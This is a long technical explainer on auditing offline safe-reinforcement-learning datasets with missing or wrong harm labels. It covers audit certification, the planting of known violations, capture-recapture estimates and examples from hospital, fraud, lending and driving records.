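### Clean data, unsafe policy

Swimmer is also the clearest failure of the main procedure. The audit had not certified the selection, but 14.5 percent of it was unsafe, which is within the 25 percent limit. The cloned policy still averaged a cost of 58.9. Cloning from a larger selection from the same ranking reduced the average cost to 14.6, so the fallback probably discarded data that the clone needed.

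Certified selections can fail in the same way. When CPL was trained on a certified Walker2d selection that was 13.9 percent unsafe, its average cost was 51, above the limit of 20. It had been just within the limit when trained on the full dataset, which was about five times as large.

Running the policy is the only way to check for this. With 2,000 new episodes for each trained policy, Haroon and Fleming could certify an average cost within the limit on ten of the fifteen tasks. A policy that passes this check may still often exceed the limit in individual episodes. In a separate calculation from 100 episodes per policy, pooled across all tasks, the upper bound on the share of episodes over the limit was 22.4 percent, compared with 62.7 percent for policies cloned from all the data. The certificate for the training set requires only the log and the labellers' judgements, with no test runs.

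The experiments also made the judgements easier than they would be in practice. The simulator's cost function supplied the answer to every comparison and audit question. The clips were also chosen using this function, from trajectories in the lowest and highest quarters of true cost. A company without harm labels could not choose clips this way, and many random pairs would contain clips that were hard to tell apart.

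### Wrong comparisons and wrong audits

Haroon and Fleming did test labelling errors, but only in the clip comparisons. They reversed up to 30 percent of the answers at random, and separately simulated a labeller who mostly confused clips of similar safety. The ranking got worse, and at 30 percent noise the share of selected trajectories that were truly safe fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on the navigation tasks and by 38 points on Swimmer.

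The guarantee held, because a poor ranking should lead to a refusal to certify when the audit is correct. However, the paper's claim that this noise never caused a false certification is too strong. Its detailed results show a false certification rate of exactly 10 percent in one setting, the most the guarantee allows.

The 200 audit labels were correct throughout. When audit labels are wrong, the guarantee applies to the share of trajectories that the auditors would call unsafe, not the share that are unsafe. If auditors miss a fifth of violations, they would label 25 percent of trajectories unsafe in a selection where 31 percent are.

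Veterinary epidemiologists have a formula for this problem, because tests for infection miss some infected animals. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* applies it to consignments of salamanders. If auditors catch each violation with probability *r*, independently, and never raise a false alarm, the chance that they report *x* unsafe trajectories is

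$$P(x)=\sum_{y\ge x}P_{\text{hyp}}(y)\binom{y}{x}r^x(1-r)^{y-x}$$

where *P*hyp(*y*) is the hypergeometric chance that the sample contains *y* truly unsafe ones. The table applies this to the selection of 150 drives, assuming that 38 are unsafe and 30 were audited. The selection passes if the auditors report at most four unsafe drives.

| Violations missed | True unsafe fraction that looks like 25% | Chance that the selection passes |
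|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 7% |
| 20% | 31% | 22% |
| 40% | 42% | 51% |

If auditors missed 40 percent of violations, the test would be little better than a coin toss for this selection, despite its nominal 10 percent error rate.

A company that knows what share of violations its auditors miss can adjust the cut-off to compensate. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes how to use the same distribution to find a safe cut-off for the number of positive results. If auditors miss 20 percent of violations, the cut-off for this selection falls from four reported unsafe drives to three, which lowers the chance of a false pass to 9.7 percent but also means that fewer good selections would pass.

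False alarms work in the opposite direction. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study how to certify the failure rate of a language model when an imperfect automatic judge does most of the labelling. If the judge catches a share *r* of real failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable cases, a true limit of α corresponds to an observed limit of

$$\alpha'=f+(r-f)\,\alpha$$

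With *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0, α′ is 20 percent. Raising *f* to 0.1 increases α′ to 27.5 percent, so a test that used 25 percent would be stricter than necessary. At the 25 percent limit, the two errors cancel when the false-alarm rate is one-third of the miss rate.

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that noisy labels usually make a related kind of guarantee more conservative, except in a few adversarial cases. This may explain why noisy labels look harmless in some settings. The result is little reassurance when auditors miss real harm but rarely report harm that isn't there.

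In practice, a company has to estimate *r* and *f*, and Feng and colleagues' test accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose auditors check 400 drives from a much larger selection. Experts separately recheck a sample containing 25 truly unsafe drives and find that the auditors caught 20 of them and raised no false alarms. At a 10 percent error rate, the selection passes if the auditors flag at most 65 of the 400 drives. If the auditors were known to be perfect, it would pass with up to 88 flagged. The calculation relies on normal approximations, so it would be less reliable for the 30 or so labels that decide a typical test by Haroon and Fleming.

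A single estimate of *r* can still mislead if auditors and clip labellers miss the same kind of violation. In the invented log, 100 of the 700 unsafe drives exceeded the limit only by following other vehicles too closely. Suppose neither group can judge distance from the video. The auditors would still catch the other 600 unsafe drives, or 86 percent of the total. But the 100 tailgating drives would look careful, so the ranking could place all of them in the top 150, making at least two-thirds of that selection unsafe. If the other 50 drives were safe, the auditors would report no violations among the 30 they checked, giving a *p* of 0.00005. The company would need to measure *r* among the highest-ranked drives, for instance by planting drives it already knows are harmful.

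## Planting known bad records to measure an audit

A company can find out what share of violations its auditors miss by slipping in drives it already knows are harmful and counting how many the auditors catch. The count also helps it estimate how many violations nobody has found.

Software engineers used this method in the 1970s. Harlan Mills described it in a 1972 IBM technical report, according to the magazine article *Software Quality* (1998). One member of a test team inserts known errors into a program, and the others look for errors. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 inserted errors, along with 219 real ones. If they also found 73 percent of the real errors, the program had 300 to begin with and 81 remain.

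*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, traces the idea to a method for counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, tag them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the tagged fish probably make up about a fifth of the population. Inserting known errors into software is statistically the same as tagging fish, provided every error is equally easy to find.

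### The procedure for a driving log

Suppose a company has 2,000 drives labelled safe and wants to know how many exceeded the cost limit. No standard procedure exists, but the software method suggests these steps:

1. Agree with safety experts on what counts as a violation, and write the rule down.
2. Copy the log. Plant 50 drives with known violations in the copy, with their costs erased and nothing else to give them away.
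3. List every planted drive in a file that the reviewers can't see.
4. Have the reviewers, or a detection program, search the whole copy and flag suspected violations.
5. Ask the experts to check the flagged drives that were already in the log.
6. Use the share of planted drives found to correct the number of natural violations, meaning those already in the log.

If the reviewers find *s* of *S* planted drives and the experts confirm *n* natural violations, the estimated number of natural violations is

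$$\hat N=\frac{n}{s/S}=\frac{nS}{s}$$

With 40 of 50 planted drives found and 24 natural violations confirmed, the estimate is 24/0.8, or 30. About six would still be hidden.

The planted drives can come from violations the company has already recorded. The DSRL outlier filter relabels such records, but it also raises their rewards, which could make them easy to spot. If the original drive stays in the copy, a detection program might also find the planted one only because it is a duplicate.

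The reviewers shouldn't see the existing harm labels either, because people tend to accept a suggested answer. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured this tendency in people labelling objects in photographs. For kitchen objects, suggesting a label raised the average share of people who chose it by 16.8 percentage points. There was no such effect for street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset.

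### How precise the estimate is

The method in the 1977 report gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 25 to 39 natural violations for this example. Planting 200 drives and finding 160 would narrow the interval only to 25 to 36. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from chance in how many natural violations the reviewers found.

The estimate is especially unreliable when the overlap is small. In one of the report's examples, two programmers each find 25 errors, and four of the errors are the same. The estimated total is 156, with a 90 percent interval of 88 to 328. If seven were the same, the estimate would be 89, with an interval of 62 to 148. Averaging the overlap over three trials narrows that last interval to 70 to 120. A company with few violations might therefore do better to repeat the review with different people than to plant more drives.

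### When natural violations are harder to find

The calculation assumes that natural violations are as easy to find as planted ones. If the reviewers find 80 percent of the planted drives but only 40 percent of the natural violations, 24 confirmed violations imply a true total of 60. The company would still estimate 30 and believe that six remained, when 36 did. Planting more drives of the same kind would make the wrong estimate look more precise.

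This error is likely, because a company can plant only violations that somebody has already found, and those were probably easier to find. The 1977 report warns that when some errors are inherently harder to find, the estimate covers only the easier ones.

It suggests sorting errors by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. The table applies this to an invented audit with two types of violation.

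| Violation | Planted | Planted drives found | Natural violations confirmed | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 40 | 38 | 19 | 20 |
| Following too closely | 10 | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Both types pooled | 50 | 40 | 24 | 30 |

The separate estimates add up to 45, which is 50 percent more than the pooled estimate. But finding two of ten planted drives is consistent with a detection rate from 3 to 56 percent, so the number of drives that involved following too closely could be anywhere from 9 to about 200. The company should therefore plant more of the violations that reviewers find hardest to spot.

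If reviewers find none of the planted drives of some type, they can't estimate how many bad drives of that type there are. In an example in the 1977 report, a program has 2,000 errors, 200 of them hard. The first programmer finds 40 of the hard errors and the second finds none. Pooling all the errors gives an estimate of about 1,706, which doesn't show that there is no estimate for the hard ones.

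A company could also plant violations that a reviewer once passed as safe and a more careful check later caught. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) used this idea for text in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, replacing correct labels with wrong ones that human annotators had given.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

The evidence comes from labelled text and images. Chong and colleagues trained a language model to identify parts of speech in tweets, with up to 20 percent of the training labels wrong. Random errors did little harm, but errors made by people steadily reduced the model's true accuracy. Its accuracy on a test set with similar errors seemed to improve, so the usual check would not have revealed the damage.

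The human errors were also harder to detect. Chong and colleagues looked for labels to which the model assigned a low probability. This made random errors easy to spot, but many human errors had probabilities as high as those of correct labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.68 on errors from individual annotators who disagreed with the final label. It scored only 0.48 on errors made by a majority of annotators, even though these were four times as common, which should have made a high score easier.

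Penquitt and colleagues studied real errors in four image datasets, two of them of street scenes, by having people relabel the images and comparing the new labels with the originals. Most of the errors were omissions, like hidden violations. In Cityscapes, one of the street-scene datasets, they found 5,249 unlabelled objects, 2,385 badly placed outlines and 85 objects with the wrong label.

They then tested three published methods for finding label errors. Earlier work had evaluated these methods mainly on artificial errors. On Cityscapes, at the settings that best balanced missed errors against false alarms, the methods found 34 to 41 percent of the real errors, and at most 24 percent of their flags were correct. Simply ranking possible errors by an object detector's confidence worked better. It found 44 percent of the errors, and 28 percent of its flags were correct.

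Detectors can do far better on planted errors than on real ones. The detector in *SELECT* (2025), which looks for mistakes in the labels of images that contain text, scored 98 out of 100 on F1 when half the labels were deliberately corrupted. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. The best F1 score on Cityscapes was 34. The tasks are too different to attribute the whole gap to planting, but *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), which trains a detector on simulated errors, acknowledges that they probably don't cover every kind of real error.

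A company should therefore treat the planted-record estimate as a likely minimum. To find out how far off it is, the company needs evidence that doesn't depend on the planted drives.

### Checking the estimate with a random sample

A random sample can provide that evidence if experts examine every drive in it carefully. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, show how to combine such a sample with a list of known cases, however unrepresentative the list is. If *k* violations are already known, *M* other drives remain, and the sample includes *m* of those with *x* violations among them, the estimated total is

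$$\hat N=k+x\,\frac{M}{m}$$

They applied the formula to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Georgia. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had returned. A random sample of 200 patients contained 31 recurrences, 12 already in the reports and 19 new. The sample included 188 of the 965 patients not already identified, so the estimated total was 64 + 19 × 965/188, or about 161, with a 95 percent interval of 130 to 204. By this estimate, the hospital reports had found only about 40 percent of the recurrences.

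In the driving example, suppose experts examine 200 of the 2,000 drives and find six violations, two of which are among the 24 the reviewers had already found. The other four are among the 198 examined drives not already known to be unsafe. Applying that rate to all 1,976 such drives gives an estimated total of 24 + 4 × 1,976/198, or about 64, with a rough 95 percent interval of 40 to 124. This is imprecise, but enough to show that the earlier estimate of 30 was too low.

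A second list of reported violations would be a poor substitute for the random sample, because both lists may miss the same cases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a 2023 review, identifies this as a possible problem in studies that combine hospital records with other disease reports, since the same doctors often supply both. Suppose a log has 30 obvious violations and 30 subtle ones, and each of two reviewers finds 90 percent of the obvious violations and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Each reviewer would find 30 violations, and about 25 would appear on both lists. The standard formula would give an estimated total of about 37 violations instead of 60.

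### When the sample contains no violations

Finding no violations in a random sample doesn't prove that the log is clean. If a share *p* of drives are unsafe, the chance that a sample of *m* contains none is about (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound of

$$p=1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

For 200 correctly labelled drives, the bound is about 1.5 percent. The log of 2,000 drives could therefore still contain nearly 30 violations. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, the experts would have to examine about 3,000 drives from a larger log.

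The bound applies to the log as a whole. If the 200 drives come equally from ten depots, each depot has only 20, and the bound for a single depot is 14 percent. The audit could therefore easily miss a broken sensor at one depot.

The bound for 200 drives rises to 1.9 percent if the experts miss 20 percent of violations, and to 3.7 percent if they miss 60 percent. Even careful labelling misses some objects. After Penquitt and colleagues relabelled their images, expert checks found that the new labels still missed 3.8 percent of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6 percent in KITTI.

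Reviewers may also wrongly flag safe drives. Epidemiologists correct for both missed cases and false alarms, as *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) notes, and a company can do the same by inverting the earlier formula for an imperfect judge. If reviewers flag 6 percent of drives, catch 80 percent of violations and wrongly flag 2 percent of safe drives, the corrected violation rate is (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or 5.1 percent. A company could measure both error rates by planting known safe drives alongside the unsafe ones.

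### Retraining until the policy fails

Planted records can also show how many more violations a learner can tolerate. The company adds them in increasing numbers, retrains the policy each time and runs it in a simulator with correct costs. The resulting tolerance curve shows how the policy's true cost changes with the outlier share. The policy fails at the share where its average cost passes the limit.

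A company can't tell from the failure point how many violations its log already contained. Suppose one company's log has no hidden violations and its learner fails after 50 planted drives. If another company's log already has 40 and its learner can tolerate 90 in all, that learner will also fail after 50 planted drives.

If the simulator is reliable, running the policy with no planted drives shows the effect of the natural violations. The rest of the curve shows how much worse the data could get before the policy becomes unsafe, which could help a company decide how thoroughly to audit future logs. Without a simulator or safe test runs, the company can't draw the curve, because the recorded costs may be wrong.

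The tolerance curve also depends on the size of each error. Xu and colleagues set the share of corrupted records and the size of the corruption separately. When corrupting rewards, they multiplied the range of random values by 30 because offline learners tend to withstand small random errors. A flat curve might mean only that the planted violations were mild.

Real errors can do less damage than planted ones. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) compared random false image labels with real mistakes from web searches at ten error rates from 0 to 80 percent. A network trained from scratch to recognise car models had an average accuracy of 54 percent with random errors and 78 percent with real ones.

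But the real errors were harder to counteract. On another image dataset with half the labels wrong, a training method designed to resist errors raised accuracy by 16.3 percentage points when the errors were random and by 2.4 when they were real. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) similarly reports that models trained on text were less affected by real errors than by random ones at the same rate, but that many remedies worked only on the random errors.

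In Chong and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, human mistakes did more harm than random ones. The type of mistake may explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues suggest that wrong images from a web search do less harm because they often resemble the right ones. A violation that resembles safe driving is still dangerous to copy, though, and the learner can pick up a bad habit if reviewers repeatedly make the same mistake. A company therefore can't assume that its learner will tolerate as many natural violations as planted ones.

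### What researchers have tried

Some parts of this audit have been tested on offline decision data, but only in simulation. The other parts are still proposals, as far as published work shows.

| Step | Status for offline decision data |
|---|---|
| Retraining with more and more planted outliers | Tried in the DSRL and CDT tests |
| Detecting records with planted noise | Tried with ADG, on noisy states, actions and rewards |
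| Certifying a selection from a random sample of labelled trajectories | Tried by Haroon and Fleming, with labels from the simulator |
| Measuring reviewers or detectors with planted hidden violations | Proposed |
| Using the detection rate to estimate the number of natural violations | Proposed |
| Combining known violations with a random sample to estimate the total | Proposed; tried on cancer records |

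The ADG experiments are the closest test of a detector, but they provide little evidence about missing costs, because erasing a cost does not add the kind of noise the detector responds to. Liu and colleagues show that the signal their detector relies on grows with the square of that noise, so halving the noise leaves a quarter of the signal.

### Keeping planted records out of training

Planted violations may be left in the data by mistake. A software engineering guide quoted by Simon Fraser University describes the same risk in software: "Inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there".

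The company should therefore keep the original log read-only and plant drives only in a copy. For each planted drive, the hidden list should give its source, its true label and every entry the company changed. After the audit, the company should remove the planted drives, transfer only the confirmed corrections to a fresh copy of the original and train the final policy on that copy.

It should then check the new training set against the list, in case a planted drive is still there under a different number. It also needs to discard any policies and cost critics it trained on the planted copy, including those from the tolerance tests, because deleting the planted records doesn't remove what a model has learned from them.

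## Medical, financial and driving records with missing harm labels

A company learns most from planted violations when they resemble the ones missing from its log. Those gaps depend on who records harm, what they notice and what they have reason to leave out. The table lists common gaps in four kinds of record, with a corruption test that would imitate each.

| Records | Who records harm | What tends to go missing | Corruption that imitates the gap | What an audit needs |
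|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treatment | Staff, in incident reports | Complications and side effects that staff don't count as harm | Hide about half of all harm events, by type and hospital | Physicians who read a random sample of charts |
| Payments and claims | Customers and investigators | Fraud that nobody has investigated or reported yet | Hide fraud that the old alert rule would miss, or return labels to an earlier date | Random investigations and dated labels |
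| Loans | The lender's accounts | Outcomes for rejected applicants | Hide outcomes for applicants whom a stricter rule would reject | Loans to a random few of the rejected |
| Driving | Sensors, annotators and the operator's crash reports | Unlabelled road users, minor crashes, events after an impact | Delete objects and recalculate costs, or erase costs after the impact | Video and a second source, such as insurance claims |

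Nobody seems to have published a test that hides harm labels in real records, retrains an offline learner and measures how much worse it performs. The closest work in medicine is *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), which tested PAINT, a program that learns to control blood glucose using rewards that patients label. When records with reversed rewards were added, performance fell significantly only if every record was wrong. The paper suggests that the learner's pessimism protected it, as it protected the hopping robots trained on wrong rewards. This is reassuring about careless labelling, but reversed rewards are a different error from unrecorded harms.

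### Harm that hospitals don't count

US hospitals log harm to patients in incident-reporting and other surveillance systems. The inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has checked how complete these logs are. It studied 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. From this sample, the office estimates that a quarter of Medicare's hospital patients nationwide were harmed and that better care could have prevented 43 percent of the events (*Adverse Events*, HHS OIG overview page).

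The office then asked the hospitals which of these events they had logged, and published the results in July 2025 in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. The hospitals responded about 266 events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49 percent of these were missing from the logs, and the office could not tell whether another 16 percent had been logged. The remaining 94 events, or 35 percent, were in the logs.

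Staff did not consider 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and usually called them known complications or side effects, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Another 20 percent were hard to distinguish from the underlying disease. For about a sixth, recording the event wasn't standard practice, and several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death.

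The DSRL filter, which hides high-cost trajectories, would reproduce this pattern poorly, because hospitals were no more likely to log severe events than temporary ones. They missed more harm from surgery and other procedures, and teaching hospitals missed more than others. A tester should therefore hide about half of the harm events regardless of severity, hide more of those that follow surgery, and hide whole categories at hospitals with narrow rules.

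Hospitals report far fewer harm events to regulators than they log. HHS OIG found in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* that federal or state rules required external reports for 15 of the 94 logged events. Hospitals reported five of those 15 and voluntarily reported seven others. A dataset built from those reports would contain 12 of the 266 events.

The office has also compared records kept by different people. *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) identified serious falls from Medicare claims and found that home-care agencies had left 55 percent of them out of their patient assessments. Reporting was worse for younger patients and for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (September 2025) found a similar problem in nursing homes. The unreported falls numbered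 nearly 18,400 of 42,000 in a year, according to NursingHome411's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025), and their share ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC.

The nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates were also the least likely to report falls. A learner that selects records with little reported harm would therefore tend to take more records, and more hidden falls, from homes that under-report. Suppose two homes each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom fall, and one home reports 90 of the falls while the other reports 40. BC-Safe would train on the records of 910 residents from the first home, including 10 who fell, and 960 from the second, including 60 who fell.

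In RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?*, a commentator rejects the inspector general's definition of harm. The commentator objects that the office counted a patient's lethargy from opioids after an ankle fracture as a harm that milder pain relief would probably have prevented, and doubts that it would have counted untreated pain. If the training records label sedation as a harm but not pain, a learner that minimizes recorded harm will withhold the opioids.

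### What a policy learns from deaths

Researchers who train treatment policies on intensive-care records often avoid the problem of incident reports by using survival as the outcome. Many of them have studied sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors treat with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a 2018 policy whose reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient died. The reward was the same for all survivors, including any the treatment had injured.

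Survival is also a noisy measure of treatment. *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite the best care. A learner may therefore credit treatments that made no difference. This is similar to the problem of the lucky gamblers described earlier, except that here the luck is partly visible in the patient's condition on arrival.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, measured how far this can mislead, using data from 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The learned policy chose among drug combinations meant to prevent clots. Most of the reward came from disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6, with each step worth 0.167. By the standard evaluation, the policy beat the physicians by 0.0069, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). With a penalty for early deterioration, the gain rose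 to 0.0101 (*p* = 0.0002).

But a model given only the patients' condition before treatment could explain 70 percent of the variation in disability. Rhee subtracted the predictable part from both the disability score and the deterioration penalty, and the gain shrank to 0.0025 (*p* = 0.291). The subtraction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect, which is too little to explain the three-quarters drop in the gain.

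Part of Rhee's standard reward depends on a measure of stroke severity after 24 hours. This measure is missing from about 80 percent of the records, and a missing value becomes a reward of zero. If zero also means "no change", the learner can't distinguish a stable patient from one whom nobody measured.

Deaths can still be useful for identifying treatments to avoid. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, look for states from which a patient will die whatever anyone does. They train one network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Its value *Q*_D for a treatment, with the sign reversed, is the lowest achievable risk of death after giving that treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. Any policy π should then obey

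$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to death at least 80 percent of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. A second network, rewarded only for recovery, serves as a check. Fatemi and colleagues estimate from records of sepsis patients that 12 percent of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival.

This method depends on an accurate record of deaths. Suppose a quarter of deaths occur after discharge and those patients are logged as recovered. A treatment with a true risk of 80 percent then appears to have a risk of 60 percent, so the method lets the policy use it twice as often. A state in which every patient dies gets a value of −0.75 instead of −1. Fatemi and colleagues set the threshold for a dead end at −0.7 in their toy example, so this state would still count as one. If 35 percent of deaths were missing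 from the log, the state's value would be −0.65 and it would no longer count as a dead end.

Uneven omissions would do more harm. A drug that only postponed death until after discharge would appear to save lives. Because *Q*_D assumes the best later care, this false benefit would also make earlier states look safer.

A hospital with 90-day follow-up could test the effect of missing deaths without adding artificial errors. It would train one policy with the deaths found during follow-up hidden and another with them included, then compare the treatments each policy recommends. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends varying the outcome definition in this way as part of any stress test. It argues that if a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, the researchers have found a problem with the specification rather than a winning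 policy.

### Fraud that nobody has found yet

Card issuers learn about most fraud days or weeks later, when customers report charges they didn't make. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait a "blind period". Anyone who trains a policy during this period and treats unreported payments as genuine trains on fraud mislabelled as genuine.

Regulators can take years to detect fraud in company accounts. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) compares the date of each fraud with the date regulators announced it. Regulators caught only 30 percent of cases in the year of the fraud, but after eight years just 2.2 percent remained undetected. The researchers therefore trust a "non-fraud" label once it is eight years old. That may be a little generous, because the 2.2 percent excludes frauds that nobody ever discovers.

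These two dates allow an unusually realistic corruption test, because the violations missing from the training labels would be ones that really escaped notice. A tester could, for instance, train a learner on the labels as they stood at the end of 2015 and score it on what regulators had announced by 2023. If 100 companies committed fraud in 2015, and the usual share became known that year, 70 of them would be labelled honest in the training data.

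Late labels also distort evaluations of detectors. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes 20 accounts that an online platform had deactivated, many of them under fraud cases recorded only later. Anyone who evaluated a detector before those cases were recorded would have counted some of its correct warnings as false alarms.

Most insurance claims never get a harm label, because insurers investigate only a small fraction of them. In the data used by *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), the label depends on how the investigation ends. Investigators may dismiss the suspicion, report the claim to the police, or remain suspicious without enough evidence to report it. A tester has to decide whether claims in the last group count as harm, and should run the test both ways.

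Hiding labels at random would imitate that gap poorly. Suppose 10,000 claims include 200 frauds, of which 120 are staged accidents that the insurer's alert rule flags and 80 are inflated repair bills that it misses. Investigators follow up the alerts and find all 120 staged accidents, so 40 percent of the frauds stay hidden. A tester who hid 40 percent at random would leave labels on about 72 staged accidents and 48 inflated bills.

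With the random version, a cost critic would estimate the costs of staged accidents and inflated bills at 60 percent of their true values. It would still rank them correctly, and multiplying every estimate by 1.67 would correct the total. With the selective version, it would estimate the cost of staged accidents correctly but estimate zero for inflated bills, which no multiplier can correct. If the new policy then chose which claims to investigate, it would ignore inflated bills, and the next log would again show none.

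Models can score well on labels that miss some of the harm, as in a simulated task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents. The task covers 308 couriers whom a company's risk system had warned but never deactivated, and the agent has to deactivate those who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed a suggestion in its instructions and used past enforcement as its labels, counting an earlier courier as a thief if the company had deactivated the account or confirmed a theft. Its models scored 0.932 on later data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. But the later data had the same kind of labels, so a thief whom the company never caught counted as honest there too.

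An insurer can find the fraud missing from its records only by investigating a random sample of the claims that raised no alert. It should also record why it investigated each claim, because a suspicious claim that investigators cleared is a different kind of evidence from a claim that nobody examined, even if both are marked "legitimate".

### Applicants who never got the loan

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. For rejected applicants, the log contains the state and the action but no outcome. Suppose a lender approved 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them defaulted, a rate of 5 percent. If it had lent to everyone, the rate could have been anything from 3.5 percent, if all 300 rejected applicants had repaid, to 33.5 percent, if none had. Applying the 5 percent rate to the rejected applicants would assume that the lender's old rule was no better than chance at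 predicting who would repay.

A tester can imitate the missing outcomes using the 700 loans whose results are known. The tester applies a stricter lending rule, which might refuse 200 of them, hides those 200 outcomes, trains a policy on the other 500, and scores it on all 700. This is more realistic than hiding 200 outcomes at random, because the hidden outcomes belong to borrowers who looked risky. The test is still too easy, because the lender originally judged even those borrowers safe enough to approve.

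To learn how often the applicants it really rejected would default, the lender has to approve a few of them at random and accept the losses. If it lent to 30 of the 300 and six defaulted, it would estimate a default rate of 20 percent for the group, with a 95 percent interval of about 8 to 39 percent. The estimated rate for all 1,000 applicants would then be about 9.5 percent, and the true rate would almost certainly be above the 5 percent in the log.

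### Missing road users and an incomplete crash report

A simulator such as MetaDrive can record every collision, but a real car's log contains only what its sensors and annotators have identified. If the logged cost depends on the distance to other road users, an unlabelled cyclist adds no cost, however close the car came.

Audits of street images suggest that missed objects are the main labelling error. For *CROWD* (2026), a collection of dashcam videos, a reviewer checked 480 frames. All 1,296 of the detector's boxes were correct, but it had missed 423 objects, about a quarter of the total. Penquitt and colleagues found that the original labels missed 11.1 percent of visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5 percent in KITTI, although the KITTI figure includes areas that the original labels marked as "don't care".

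Harmful events are probably missing less often than objects are. Penquitt and colleagues made a second count, limited to objects at least 40 pixels tall whose identity was clear to nearly all annotators. They found 961 such objects missing from KITTI, equal to 2.4 percent of the original labels, compared with 22,710 in the full count. A road user whom the car nearly hits will usually be large in the picture. A tester should therefore delete small and partly hidden objects much more often than large ones, then recalculate the costs.

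Scoring a system on the same incomplete labels it was trained on also hides the damage here. One detector trained on KITTI's original labels had an average precision of 78.5 out of 100 on those labels and 27.3 on the corrected ones. Part of that drop may only reflect areas the detector had learned to ignore. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) lists the lack of any systematic review among the problems that practitioners describe, so companies may repeat such errors for years.

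Crash reports also have gaps. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet before it stopped. Cruise filed the required reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) one day and ten days after the crash, but neither mentioned the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from Cruise. Cruise maintained that it had carried out a reasonable review in good faith. Fortune (2024) reported on 30 September 2024 that Cruise had agreed to pay $1.5 million. Cruise also added detail to four reports on other crashes.

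This omission differs from those in the DSRL test because the log recorded the crash. A similar error in training data would keep the cost of the impact but erase the costs of the next few seconds. A cost critic trained on that data would learn to assign a cost to collisions but not to driving on after one. An audit of only the drives labelled safe would miss this error, so the sample must also include drives labelled harmful.

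Minor crashes may never be reported. Police records alone can't show how many are missing, but comparing them with insurance claims or hospital admissions could give a minimum, as Medicare claims did for falls.

### A full audit of sepsis treatment data

Suppose ten hospitals pool 10,000 intensive-care stays for sepsis, 1,000 from each, to learn when to give fluids and vasopressors. A stay has a cost of 1 if the treatment harmed the patient, and the cost limit is 0.10, or one harmful stay in ten. Incident reports mark 600 stays as harmful. On these labels, the physicians' own treatment has a normalised cost of 0.6 (0.06 divided by the limit), so a policy that imitated the physicians would seem safe.

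The hospitals could check this in seven steps:

1. Agree on what counts as harm, in a narrow version (serious injury) and a broad one (any harm, including expected side effects).
2. Find every field in which a blank has become a zero, and mark the blanks as unknown.
3. Draw 40 stays at random from each hospital, whether or not they have an incident report, and hide the reports from the reviewers.
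4. Have nurses screen the charts, and have physicians read every chart that the nurses flag and a random quarter of the rest.
5. Estimate how many stays were harmful and which types of harm the incident reports missed.
6. Correct the costs, retrain the policy, and then hide more labels to see how much it depends on them.
7. Run the policy without acting on its advice, and have physicians review the cases where it disagrees with the treatment given.

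The broad definition suits this purpose even if nobody was at fault. A treatment may be worth giving despite a side effect, but the learner can take the side effect into account only if the log includes it.

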